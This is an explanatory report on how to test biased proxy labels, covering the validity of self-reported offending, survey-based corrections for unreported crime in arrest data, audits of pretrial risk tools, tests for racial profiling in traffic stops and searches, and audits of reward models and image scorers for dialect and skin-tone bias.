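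Maxfield, Weiler and Widom (2000) questioned adults with an average age of 28, many of whom had suffered abuse or neglect as children. Of those with an arrest on file, 73% reported having been arrested. Black respondents reported arrests less often than white ones, but the difference was largest among people with few arrests and much smaller among frequent offenders. In their summary, Thornberry and Krohn cite this study as evidence against differential validity by race, a stronger conclusion than its results support. The study also found that 21% of people with no arrest on file reported having been arrested. They may have been mistaken, or the files may have been incomplete.

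### Which of the two is wrong?

Weis takes the low correlation for Black males in Seattle as a sign that they underreported their offenses. Elliott has argued that police may be more likely to stop Black youths and to record offenses against them wrongly. The correlation itself fits either view. If the errors in the survey and in the record are unrelated, then

correlation of survey with record = correlation of survey with truth × correlation of record with truth.

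Suppose that for most groups the survey correlates 0.80 with true offending and the record 0.75. The product is 0.60, about the correlation between survey and record that the Seattle study found for those groups. The correlation of 0.35 for Black males could mean that the survey's correlation with true offending falls to 0.47 while the record's stays at 0.75. It could also mean that the survey's stays at 0.80 while the record's falls to 0.44, or that both fall somewhat. Offending might also vary less within that group, which would lower the correlation even if the errors were no larger.

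Percentages of unreported offenses have the same weakness, although they seem to be clearer evidence of respondents' errors. When an offense appears in the file but not in the survey, the respondent may have hidden it, forgotten it, described it differently or never committed it. Some respondents in the national survey told interviewers that the police had simply been harassing them.

Errors in the records could explain the whole gap only if they were very common. Suppose that respondents of both races admit 90% of their real offenses and that the white records are entirely correct. To bring the reported share down to 67%, about a quarter of the offenses in Black males' files would have to be ones they did not commit. For serious offenses, with an admission rate of 80%, that fraction would have to be nearly half. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, particularly for serious crimes. Weis adds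 that in a large Philadelphia study, 90% of juveniles who had contact with the police confessed to them. But a smaller share of false or mislabeled entries could explain part of the difference.

The evidence on lying is inconsistent. In a national study of high school seniors, more Black than white students said they would not admit to using marijuana or heroin if they had used it. Yet when the Seattle researchers questioned teenagers using a device that was supposed to detect the stress of lying, more white than Black males changed a "no" to a "yes". The way researchers asked the questions also mattered. Black males left out 22% of their recorded offenses in face-to-face interviews where they gave their names, compared with 34% to 39% under the other three conditions, which used questionnaires or promised anonymity. Trouble with reading could explain the worse results on questionnaires,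 but not in anonymous interviews. Huizinga and Elliott conclude that some racial difference in reporting is probably real but that nobody knows its size or cause.

Gold (1970) checked survey answers without using police files, by asking teenagers about their friends' delinquency and then surveying the friends. Of the friends said to have committed an offense, 72% admitted everything and 17% concealed something, while the remaining cases were uncertain. Gold found no significant differences between groups defined by race and sex, but the samples were small and could have missed real differences. The check was also incomplete because friends know about only some of each other's offenses.

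### Urine tests

Drug use is the one offense for which researchers can check answers against a physical trace. Starting in 1987, the Drug Use Forecasting program interviewed people at police booking stations and asked them for anonymous urine samples. More than 90% agreed to an interview, and over 80% of those gave a sample. The National Institute of Justice's *1988 Drug Use Forecasting Annual Report* (1990) compares the interview answers with the test results. Among men arrested in New York, 47% reported recent cocaine use and 74% tested positive. For marijuana, 28% reported use and 30% tested positive.

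The cocaine figures show heavy underreporting. Interviewers asked about use in the previous 24 to 48 hours, while the test could detect use in the previous two or three days, but an extra day or so is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 percentage points. If everyone who reported using cocaine also tested positive, about 64% of detectable users admitted it.

The marijuana figures look better than they are, because the test can detect marijuana several weeks after use, so honest answers about the past two days should often give a lower figure than the test. A near match may mean that arrestees used marijuana often and reported it honestly, that some of them reported older use, or that the test missed some users. Equal totals also do not show that the people who reported use are the same people who tested positive. In Houston, 15% of men reported recent marijuana use and 43% tested positive. The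 longer detection period could explain some of that difference without any lying.

The program also shows how underreporting can distort a comparison. Fewer than 20% of men arrested in New Orleans reported recent cocaine use, although 51% tested positive. Cocaine use was more than twice as common among men arrested in New York as among those arrested in New Orleans according to the interviews, but about 1.5 times as common according to the urine tests. The difference looked larger in the interviews because men in New Orleans were less willing to admit their drug use.

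Researchers have looked for similar differences by race. *The reliability of self-reported drug use*, a study of 2,400 arrestees in Omaha between 1987 and 1991, found that nonwhite arrestees were more likely to misreport cocaine use, as were people arrested for felonies. Such findings need careful interpretation, because only people who have used a drug can hide it. Suppose half of one group and a quarter of another are users, and 40% of the users in each group lie. Then 20% of the first group and 10% of the second give a false denial, although users in both are equally honest. In *Differences in the Validity of Self-Reported Drug Use Across Five Factors*, Rosay, Najaka and Herz (2000) used data on 4,752 Black and white arrestees in four cities to try to separate real differences in honesty from differences in the opportunity to underreport. An auditor comparing error rates between groups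 has to separate them too.

Hair samples can reveal drug use over a longer period. *Comparison between self-report and hair analysis of illicit drug use* reports results for middle-aged men whom researchers had followed since 1972. The men's answers generally agreed well with the hair results. Apparent underreporting of cocaine was more common among men who identified as African American or as another nonwhite group. This difference shows that those men were less honest only if the hair test works equally well for every group. If the same dose left more cocaine in one group's hair, honest answers from that group would look like underreporting.

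None of this gives a general figure for how truthful surveys are. People at a booking station have unusual reasons to be careful about what they admit, although someone facing a robbery charge may see little harm in admitting drug use. In a smoking study that took saliva samples from teenagers in Muscatine, Iowa, researchers estimated that 95% to 96% of the teenagers' answers were accurate. Laboratory tests also cannot check answers about crimes such as burglary.

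### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

If people conceal offenses because they fear the consequences, they may be more truthful when nobody can tell what their answer means. The *randomized response technique* works on this principle. The interviewer asks whether the respondent has ever smoked marijuana, and the respondent flips a coin out of the interviewer's sight. On heads the respondent says "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails the respondent answers truthfully. A "yes" no longer incriminates anyone, but the researcher can still work out the rate for the whole group. If π is the true share of users, then

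share answering "yes" = ½ + ½ × π, so π = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1.

In Thornberry and Krohn's example, 70 of 100 respondents say "yes". About 50 of those answers are due to the coin toss, and the other 20 come from the 50 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the coin will not land on heads exactly 50 times and half of the answers carry no information about marijuana. With a true rate of 40%, the technique needs about 3.5 times as many respondents as a direct question to reach the same margin of error. The technique also relies on people following the instructions, and someone who has never used drugs may dislike having to say "yes".

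Two major tests of randomized response on crime gave different results. In Seattle, Weis and Van Alstyne (1979) used it for eight of the 69 offenses and got about the same rates as with ordinary questions. Tracy and Fox (1981) visited people who had been arrested in Philadelphia and asked how many times they had been arrested, using the coin-type procedure for some and a normal interview for others. Randomized response reduced the error by about 10% overall. Answers from people with one arrest became less accurate, but the error for people with several arrests fell by about 74%.

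The Philadelphia test is more informative than the Seattle one because Tracy and Fox could compare the answers with known arrests. In Seattle, Weis and Van Alstyne could see only whether the rates changed. Their respondents had also already answered the same questions directly, so some may have wanted to stay consistent. Tracy and Fox also found that errors in the normal interviews were related to sex, income and number of arrests, while errors under randomized response were not related to any characteristic they examined. If that result holds generally, randomized response replaces errors that distort group comparisons with random ones, which a larger sample can average out. But the result comes from one study of arrests, and the Seattle teenagers were asked about offenses.

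Many surveys now let people answer sensitive questions on a computer, often with the questions playing over headphones. Thornberry and Krohn cite a review of 18 studies in which computer-based methods produced more admissions than paper questionnaires or interviewers did. More admissions may mean more honesty, but Thornberry and Krohn note that the higher figures still need checking against outside evidence.

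### Testing the second instrument first

A survey corrected with a record check depends on police records, so it is no longer an independent measure for judging the police. In Seattle, Black and white youths reported about equal offending, but Black males reported 67% of their recorded offenses and white males 90%. Dividing each group's self-reported offending by its reporting rate raises the Black-to-white ratio from about 1 to about 1.3. Using the rates for serious offenses, 43% and 80%, raises it to about 1.9, close to the two-to-one ratio in the official records.

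The corrected survey's apparent support for the records is circular because the correction treats every recorded offense as real. If police had wrongly recorded many offenses by Black youths, the correction would count each error as an offense the respondent had hidden and pull the survey results toward the biased records. It also assumes that people hide offenses unknown to the police at the same rate as known ones, which no record check can test.

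When a second instrument disagrees with a proxy, an analyst should therefore test that instrument within each group, and against something other than the proxy, before concluding that the proxy is biased. The instrument need not be very accurate to pass. *Discrepant Values, Correlated Measures*, which compared arrestees' answers with urine tests in 13 cities, argues that populations can still be compared despite underreporting if the ratio of self-reports to the objective measure is reasonably stable.

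## How can survey data correct what police records leave out?

In the victim survey, victims also say whether the police found out about each crime they describe. The *reporting rate* is the share of offenses that become known to the police. Researchers can use it to estimate how many offenses are missing from police records and how often an offense ends in an arrest, neither of which the records alone can show.

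### One rate for each type of offense

Blumstein and Cohen (1979), in *Estimation of Individual Crime Rates from Arrest Records*, wanted to know how many crimes an active offender commits in a year. They had the arrest histories of 5,338 people whom police had arrested for serious crimes in Washington, D.C. To get from arrests to crimes, they needed the chance that a crime leads to an arrest, which is the product of two ratios:

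arrests / all offenses = (arrests / reported offenses) × (reported offenses / all offenses).

The chance of arrest for a crime is the ratio of arrests to crimes known to police, taken from police statistics, multiplied by the reporting rate, taken from the survey. Washington police made 2,650 robbery arrests in 1971 and knew of about 11,600 robberies, a ratio of 0.23. Victims said that the police had learned of 69% of robberies, so the chance of arrest was 0.23 × 0.69, or about 0.16. For aggravated assault, it was 0.55 × 0.52, or about 0.29.

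These figures compare arrests with incidents, but several people may commit one robbery together. Victims described an average of 2.3 robbers per incident, and allowing for this lowered the estimated chance that police arrest any given robber to about 7%. Counting robbers instead of incidents changed the estimate more than including unreported robberies did.

Offenses without a victim have no survey-based reporting rate. For drug and weapons offenses, Blumstein and Cohen assumed a rate of 12.5%, a quarter of the average for crimes with victims, and called the choice arbitrary. If they had assumed 25%, their estimated chance of arrest for a drug offense would have doubled.

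Blumstein and Cohen checked their estimates from arrest histories against interviews in which California prison inmates reported their own crimes. The arrest histories implied that a burglar at liberty commits 5.7 burglaries a year, and the inmates' answers implied 7.2. For the four crimes that both sources covered, the estimates were within about 40% of each other once the robbery comparison included only armed robberies. Blumstein and Cohen argue that two methods with such different errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. But agreement this loose could easily hide a difference of a third between groups, and Blumstein and Cohen assumed the same chance of arrest for every offender, so the check doesn't measure error that varies by group.

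Another way to estimate a reporting rate is to divide the number of crimes in police statistics by the number the survey implies. Baughman (2020), in *The Problem of Clearance Rates and Criminal Accountability*, gets 131% this way for motor vehicle theft in 2018. A true rate cannot exceed 100%, so the two sources must cover different thefts. For example, a household survey misses vehicles stolen from businesses. For other crimes, a similar mismatch could produce a wrong rate below 100%, where the error would not be obvious. Asking victims whether the police knew avoids this problem.

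### A rate for each record

Using a single reporting rate for each type of offense also works only if the crimes in police records resemble the reported crimes in the survey. Suppose victims report 80% of assaults that cause serious injury and 40% of other assaults. In the survey, half of all assaults cause serious injury, so the average reporting rate is 60%. A police department has records of 80 serious assaults and 80 others, and has made 60 arrests. Dividing the 160 records by 0.6 gives 267 assaults and an arrest rate of 22.5%. But the 80 serious cases represent 100 assaults and the other 80 represent 200, so the correct total is 300 and the arrest rate is 20%.

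The mix of crimes in police records can differ from the mix in survey data. In the data for *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023), victims knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey but 85% of those in the police records. The paper's method therefore estimates a separate reporting rate for each record.

The first step uses 11,145 violent incidents from the victim survey between 2003 and 2020, each with one victim and one offender. A logistic regression estimates the chance that the police learned of an incident with characteristics z:

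π(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ·z)).

The characteristics include the type of crime, the age, sex and race of the victim and offender, their relationship, any injury or weapon, and the region. The coefficients γ determine how much each one matters. For instance, the odds that the police knew about a crime were 2.8 times as high when there was a serious injury as when there was none.

The second step applies these estimates to about 3.3 million police records from 16 states between 2006 and 2015. Each record gets a weight of 1/π(z). If only a quarter of incidents like the one in the record become known to the police, the record counts as four offenses: itself and three that the police never heard about. With n records, the estimates are

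total offenses N̂ = Σ 1/π(zᵢ), reporting rate = n / N̂, arrest rate = arrests / N̂.

The arrests need no weights. Police cannot arrest anyone for an offense they do not know about, so the records already contain every arrest.

Fogliato and colleagues then fit a second logistic regression for q(x), the chance that an offense with characteristics x ends in an arrest. Here x includes everything in z plus details found only in police data, such as the state and the size of the police force. An ordinary logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that predicted arrests match actual arrests, both in total and for each characteristic. Because each record now represents 1/π(zᵢ) offenses, the matching condition becomes

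Σ [Aᵢ − q(xᵢ)/π(zᵢ)] xᵢ = 0,

where Aᵢ is 1 if the incident led to an arrest and 0 if it did not.

### Why the reporting rates might not transfer

Researchers cannot link an incident in the survey to its police record. The method therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly:

P(police know | z) among survey incidents = P(police know | z) among offenses in the police data's area.

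The two sources may contain different mixes of crimes, but crimes with the same listed characteristics must be equally likely in both to become known to the police.

Differences between neighborhoods could make this assumption false. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people are more willing to report crimes when they regard the police as just and legitimate, and that men in poorer neighborhoods are less willing to report. The survey data that Fogliato and colleagues used contain little information about location beyond the region and whether the place is in a metropolitan area. If the victims of Black offenders more often live where people distrust the police, the model will overestimate how often those victims report. It will then count too few offenses by Black offenders, which will make their arrest rate look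 too high.

The listed characteristics also predict reporting only weakly. Given one incident that the police learned of and one that they did not, the model assigns the first a higher chance of being reported somewhat more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model therefore leaves out most of what leads people to report. This is not a problem if the missing influences are unrelated to the offender's race and work the same way in both sources, but that cannot be checked with these data.

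The same characteristic may also mean different things in the two sources. For sex offenses, survey respondents reported serious injuries far more often than police recorded them. If an officer leaves out an injury, the model treats the case as one that victims seldom report and gives it too much weight.

Fogliato and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing the first regression with a more flexible combination of machine-learning models. The results for robbery and assault barely changed, but the estimated reporting rate for sex offenses rose substantially. This comparison shows how much the results depend on the form of the model, but it can't show whether the estimated rates hold outside the survey, because both versions were fitted to the same survey data.

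The police also do not record every crime they hear about. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes a victim's report from the police's decision to record it, but combines the two in a single rate because police forces rarely provide the data to separate them. Fogliato and colleagues assume that police record every crime they hear about. Because this is not quite true, they describe their arrest rates as upper bounds.

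### What the correction changed

Police learned of about half of violent offenses, and about one in five ended in an arrest. The table gives the estimates for incidents with one offender. Most Hispanic offenders count as white in these records.

| | All violent | Sex offense | Robbery | Aggravated assault | Simple assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offenses known to police** | | | | | |
| Black offenders | 48% | 21% | 55% | 63% | 47% |
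| White offenders | 44% | 19% | 51% | 60% | 45% |
| **Arrests per known offense** | | | | | |
| Black offenders | 37% | 22% | 17% | 40% | 38% |
| White offenders | 49% | 24% | 33% | 56% | 50% |
| **Arrests per offense** | | | | | |
| Black offenders | 17% | 5% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| White offenders | 21% | 5% | 17% | 34% | 22% |

The police learned of offenses by Black offenders slightly more often, although the overall difference is not statistically significant. They made arrests for those offenses less often, as in the 2018 national figures.

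Most of the gap in arrests between white and Black offenders disappeared when Fogliato and colleagues compared similar incidents. For aggravated assaults known to police, the odds of arrest were about 1.9 times as high for white offenders as for Black offenders. Accounting for characteristics such as injury, relationship and location reduced this ratio to 1.09, and correcting for unreported crimes reduced it to 1.03. The final ratios for simple assault and sex offenses were also close to 1. Only robbery still showed a clear difference, with a ratio of 1.23.

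The correction had a larger effect on the estimate for guns. Among robberies known to police, the odds of arrest were about 20% lower when the offender had a firearm. After the correction, the difference almost vanished, probably because victims report gun crimes more often, so police files contain many unsolved gun robberies but miss many unsolved robberies without a gun.

A ratio near 1 after adjustment suggests that police treat similar incidents alike. But as with marijuana, judging arrests as a proxy for offending requires the unadjusted rate of arrests per offense. Police made arrests in 9% of robberies by Black offenders and 17% of robberies by white offenders, so the records understate robbery by Black offenders relative to white offenders.

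This is hard to reconcile with the close match between national victim reports and robbery arrests. Robberies by groups, which the national figures include, showed a narrower gap in the same direction, so they do not resolve that. The conflict may come from differences between the 16 states and the rest of the country, or from how the records classify Hispanic offenders.

The race coefficient also depends on which crimes the analyst includes. In 2021, Fogliato and several of the same researchers had found in records from 16 states that even its sign could change between subsets of crimes. Similarly, in the later data, the offender's race made little difference to the chance of arrest when the victim was white, but arrest was considerably more likely for white offenders when the victim was Black. A ratio close to 1 for all assaults is an average of these effects, and a place with a different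 mix of victims could have a different average. An auditor therefore cannot safely apply a correction estimated on one set of crimes to another.

### When errors at two stages cancel

If victims report one group's offenses more often, but police make arrests in a smaller share of that group's known cases, the two differences offset each other partly or even exactly. Suppose the police learn of 50% of group A's offenses and 45% of group B's, and make an arrest in 36% of the known cases in A and 40% in B. The chance of arrest per offense is then 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18 in A and 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 in B.

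An audit of arrests per offense would find nothing wrong, and the arrest record would compare the groups correctly. But the agreement lasts only as long as both differences do:

| | Known offenses, A | Known offenses, B | Arrests, A | Arrests, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 500 | 450 | 180 | 180 |
| B's reporting rate rises to 50% | 500 | 500 | 180 | 200 |
| A's arrest rate per known offense rises to 40% | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |

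Each change removes an inequality but makes the arrest record less accurate. In the second row, B appears to offend about 11% more than A, although the only change is in how often people call the police. In the third row, A appears to offend more than B, after a reform that made the police more even-handed. The arrests would match again, at 200 each, only if both changes happened together.

*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* cites evidence that Americans have become more likely to report crime over time. An auditor needs separate measurements of each stage, not just the final 18%, to work out how such a change in reporting will affect the record.

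The cancellation also happens only in the arrest records. Even under the original rates, a list of known offenses contains 500 from A and 450 from B, so a tool trained on crime reports would inherit an error that a tool trained on arrests would not.

### Auditing a risk tool against estimated offenses

A natural way to test a risk tool is to compare the scores of Black and white people with similar arrest histories. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) did this for 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas. They calculated scores from four tools with public formulas: two from the Public Safety Assessment, one from Virginia, and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. Then they matched people on age, sex and the number of arrests for each type of offense. Black people scored higher than matched white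 people, but only by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range.

This test is fair only if equal arrests mean equal offending. To match people on offenses instead, Zilka and colleagues estimated each demographic group's crimes as

offenses = arrests / arrest rate.

The researchers took arrest rates for violence and property crime from the victim survey, and rates for drug offenses and drunk driving from the national drug-use survey. If police make an arrest for 10% of one group's offenses and 5% of another's, 100 arrests represent 1,000 offenses in the first group and 2,000 in the second. They assigned the missing offenses at random to people within each group, favoring those with more arrests for the same type of crime. They then matched people again using these partly simulated histories.

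| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

On the first tool's scale of 1 to 6, the gap grew from about 0.06 points to 0.36. The tools add points for a person's record, so if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, those people get longer records and higher scores. Matching on arrests hides this, because it compares a Black person with a white person who had to commit more offenses to get the same record.

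The direction of this result follows almost directly from the arrest rates used as inputs, so the simulation mainly adds an estimate of its size. The main results assume that people who already have an arrest record committed all of their group's estimated crime, but the Black–white gaps changed little when the researchers lowered this share or varied how strongly past arrests affected the assignment of missing offenses. A bigger weakness is the use of national arrest rates for one county. The drug arrest rates are also per user, not per occasion of use, so they do not separate heavier enforcement from more frequent use.

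For Hispanic people, matching on estimated offenses made little consistent difference, and the results shifted with the assumptions. The victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for Hispanic offenders, so the researchers used white offenders' rates for violence and property crime. The comparison could therefore detect only bias from drug and drunk-driving arrests.

Those arrests probably affect the Black–white gap too. Zilka and colleagues suggest they are the likely reason the tool for any new arrest showed a larger gap than the tool for violence. The two-step estimates are consistent with this, since they show fewer arrests per violent offense for Black offenders than for white ones. A correction based on those rates alone would tend to shrink the gap in scores, so an auditor has to correct each type of offense separately. Zilka and colleagues recommend that developers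 consider giving less weight to arrests for offenses, such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest differs most between groups.

When no survey could supply a rate for drug offenses, Blumstein and Cohen picked a single value. An auditor can instead try a range of values. The 2020 reanalysis of COMPAS by Fogliato and colleagues treats the amount of label bias as an adjustable parameter, α. The auditor recalculates the tool's error rates for a range of values of α to find how much hidden reoffending would overturn a finding. If a small amount would overturn it, the arrest data cannot support the finding.

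## What can be tested when there is only one set of labels?

The corrections for unreported crime all relied on a survey. Developers who train reward models often have only their raters' choices, which aren't enough on their own to calculate how the errors differ between groups. An auditor may still have other useful information, such as what the labelers could see or how their decisions turned out. If not, the auditor can still calculate how much error would overturn a finding.

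### Stops before and after dark

Police record the drivers they stop but not the ones they let pass. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops than of residents, officers may be singling them out, but Black residents may also drive more or live where police patrol more. To get around this problem, Grogger and Ridgeway (2005), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, proposed comparing stops made in daylight with stops made after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race before deciding whether to make a stop. If race affects their decisions, the Black share of stops should be smaller after dark.

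Different people drive at noon and at midnight, so Grogger and Ridgeway used only evening stops and compared those made in daylight with those made in darkness at the same clock time. For example, 7 p.m. is light in June and dark in December. This comparison, called the veil-of-darkness test, assumes that the light does not change who is on the road at a given time or how they drive.

Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of profiling in Oakland, California. RAND's *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly*, a brief on 7,607 stops in the city in 2003, also reports little evidence of profiling in the decision to stop. Stop records from 21 state patrol agencies and 35 city police departments between 2011 and 2018 do show some evidence of it. The odds that a stopped driver was Black were about 3% lower after dark for state patrols and 4% lower for city police. These differences are statistically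 clear but small. If 20% of the drivers stopped in daylight were Black, a 4% drop in the odds would put the share after dark at about 19.4%.

Seasonal differences in who drives are one possible source of error, because 7 p.m. is dark only in the colder months. The national figures therefore use only stops within about a month of a daylight-saving change, which switches 7 p.m. between dark and light overnight.

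Street lighting can also make the test understate profiling, because it may let officers see drivers after dark. *How Dark is Dark?* (Horrace and Rohlin, 2016) added the locations of streetlights in Syracuse, New York, and the results moved toward finding profiling of Black drivers.

If Black drivers expect officers to single them out, they may also drive more carefully in daylight, which would lower their share of daylight stops and hide the profiling. In some cities the Black share of stops was higher after dark, which at face value means that police discriminate against white drivers. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2017) question that interpretation.

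Even if darkness completely hid a driver's race, the test would detect only errors caused by officers seeing it. It would miss the error when marijuana arrests overstate one group's drug use because that group buys outdoors more often.

### The same text in two dialects

Researchers can also vary what a rater knows. In 2019, Sap and colleagues told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those raters were less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended on more than the text.

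Reward models are easier to test this way because an auditor can change the input at will. The auditor changes a sign of group membership in a text, keeps the content the same, and compares the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*, comparing texts in African American Language (AAL) with texts in what they call White Mainstream English (WME).

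Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a chosen reply and a rejected one. Human annotators made some of these choices, and others are based on the assumption that a strong model's reply is better than a weak model's. They removed programming questions, because translation could break the code, which left 1,843 examples. They then translated the prompts and both replies into African American Language (AAL) using ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" When three AAL speakers checked the grammar rules, each rule was right in at least 91.4% of cases. Linguistics students who spoke AAL rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but 3.01 for naturalness.

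The 17 models all did fairly well on RewardBench and varied in size, training data and design. Mire and colleagues counted a model as accurate on an example if it gave the chosen reply the higher score. Every model was less accurate in AAL than in WME, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. On the PIN question, one model gave the higher score to a refusal in WME but to the reply "1234" in AAL.

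All 17 models also scored the AAL version of a reply lower than the WME version, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, depending on the model. They did so even when the prompt was in AAL, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

When the training algorithm compares replies to the same prompt, the penalty on AAL replies would push a chatbot toward answering AAL speakers in WME, whereas a constant penalty on AAL prompts would cancel out. The loss of accuracy would also affect training, since it means that the reward model more often ranks the worse reply first.

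The preference for WME replies may not be an error, though. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. If most AAL speakers would rather get answers in WME, a reward model that favors WME correctly reflects the preferences it is meant to measure. A paired test shows whether dialect affects the scores, but an auditor can't judge whether it should without knowing those preferences. The accuracy result is stronger evidence of error because it compares the scores with a judgment about which reply is better.

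### When the edit changes something else

Text rated 3 out of 5 for naturalness may lose points for being awkward rather than for being in AAL. Mire and colleagues repeated the score comparison on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, most of them AAL tweets paired with a human translation into WME. This time six models scored the WME texts higher, nine scored the AAL texts higher, and two showed no significant difference.

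The mixed result weakens the claim that reward models generally give lower scores to AAL but does not refute it. The tweets had no prompts, so the models scored them as replies to a blank prompt. Tweets are also unlike the chatbot replies that reward models normally score. The human-written pairs had no chosen and rejected replies, so they could not test the loss of accuracy.

A placebo, meaning an edit of the same kind that doesn't change group membership, separates the two explanations better. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used placebos to audit four models that score image quality. Developers use such scorers to filter training data and to choose among generated images. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Two of the scorers, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, tended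 to score the original photograph higher than both the lighter and darker versions. An auditor who had only darkened the faces would have concluded that these scorers were biased against dark skin.

Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times as large as for skin with LAION-Aesthetics (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times as large with PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). The intervals are too wide to show that the penalties are equal, but most of the effect is clearly not specific to skin. But the scorers differed across the four kinds of edit, which changed the skin, background, hue or sharpness. LAION-Aesthetics penalized all four, PickScore three, ImageReward only blurring, and HPSv2 none. PickScore rewarded strong blurring.

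Testing on computer-generated faces gave a misleading result. On 54 generated portraits, LAION-Aesthetics seemed to score darker skin higher, and picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by about one step on a standard six-step scale. On the real photographs, it scored lighter skin slightly higher, and the shift nearly disappeared. Xu attributes most of the original effect to how the image generator renders different skin tones.

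The scorers could still be racially biased despite these results, because changing the lightness of skin does not change hair or facial features. Xu also describes an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared whole racial categories. They found that when developers optimized images for ImageReward and HPS scores, more than 80% of Black subjects came out looking white.

Xu proposes that an attribute is suitable for this kind of audit if an editor can change it in isolation, reversibly and with few side effects, and can measure the change. Skin lightness meets these conditions, but body width does not, because widening a torso distorts the picture. When Xu tried editing body width, scores fell as the distortion increased and had almost no relation to the width itself.

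Dialect is closer to body width, because nobody can change a sentence's dialect without changing its words. An auditor could still use a placebo, such as edits that make a text equally awkward but point to no group. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions another remedy, the double rewrite of Reber and colleagues. The auditor rewrites a text into the other style and then back, and compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the side effects of rewriting. *RewardExplainer* itself looks for features that raise a reward model's scores by adding a feature to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. Damage from rewriting would lower both scores, so it could not make a feature pass. Even the best version of the system proposed features that passed both tests less than half the time.

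### Comparing success rates

Another approach, called an outcome test, looks at what happened after the decision, such as whether police who searched a car found contraband. The economist Gary Becker argued that if officers hold everyone to the same standard, searches of each group should succeed equally often. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The test uses only the people police searched, so it doesn't require a count of who was on the road.

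An outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group, can still mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance treat both groups alike, yet 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of their searches of Black drivers do. The success rate averages over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold, so it depends on how risk varies within each group as well as on the threshold.

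The threshold test of Simoiu and colleagues estimates the bar itself. It assumes that an officer judges each driver's chance p of carrying contraband and searches if p is at least t, the threshold for drivers of that race in that police department. Then

search rate = P(p ≥ t), success rate = average of p among drivers with p ≥ t.

The values of p for each race and department follow a curve whose mean and spread are unknown. Including t, that makes three unknowns but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search 71% of red drivers and succeed 39% of the time, and they search 64% of blue drivers and succeed 44% of the time. These rates fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers with a threshold for blue drivers of either 35%, which would be discrimination against red drivers, or 25%, which would be discrimination against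 blue drivers.

To get a single answer, the test assumes that each curve combines an effect of race that is the same in every department with an effect of department that is the same for every race. With four groups and 100 departments, this assumption cuts the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

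| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimated thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers were lower than for white drivers in nearly every department. In Raleigh, the threshold test contradicted the outcome test. Searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which under the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6.4%) than for white drivers (8.8%). In the threshold test's model, the higher success rate came from a small number of Black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband.

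The results depend heavily on the assumption about the curves. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, point out that the estimated thresholds depend on the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. Goel himself helped to invent the threshold test.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler rule, which is to conclude that police discriminate against a group only if they search it more often than another group and find contraband less often. They prove that this rule is right if the share of people who belong to the group steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. One of the two groups is then riskier throughout. If police search the riskier group more but find contraband less often, they must be applying a lower threshold to it, because with equal thresholds those searches would succeed at least as often as searches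 of the other group. If police search the less risky group more, they must also be applying a lower threshold to it, because with equal thresholds they would search it no more often than the other group.

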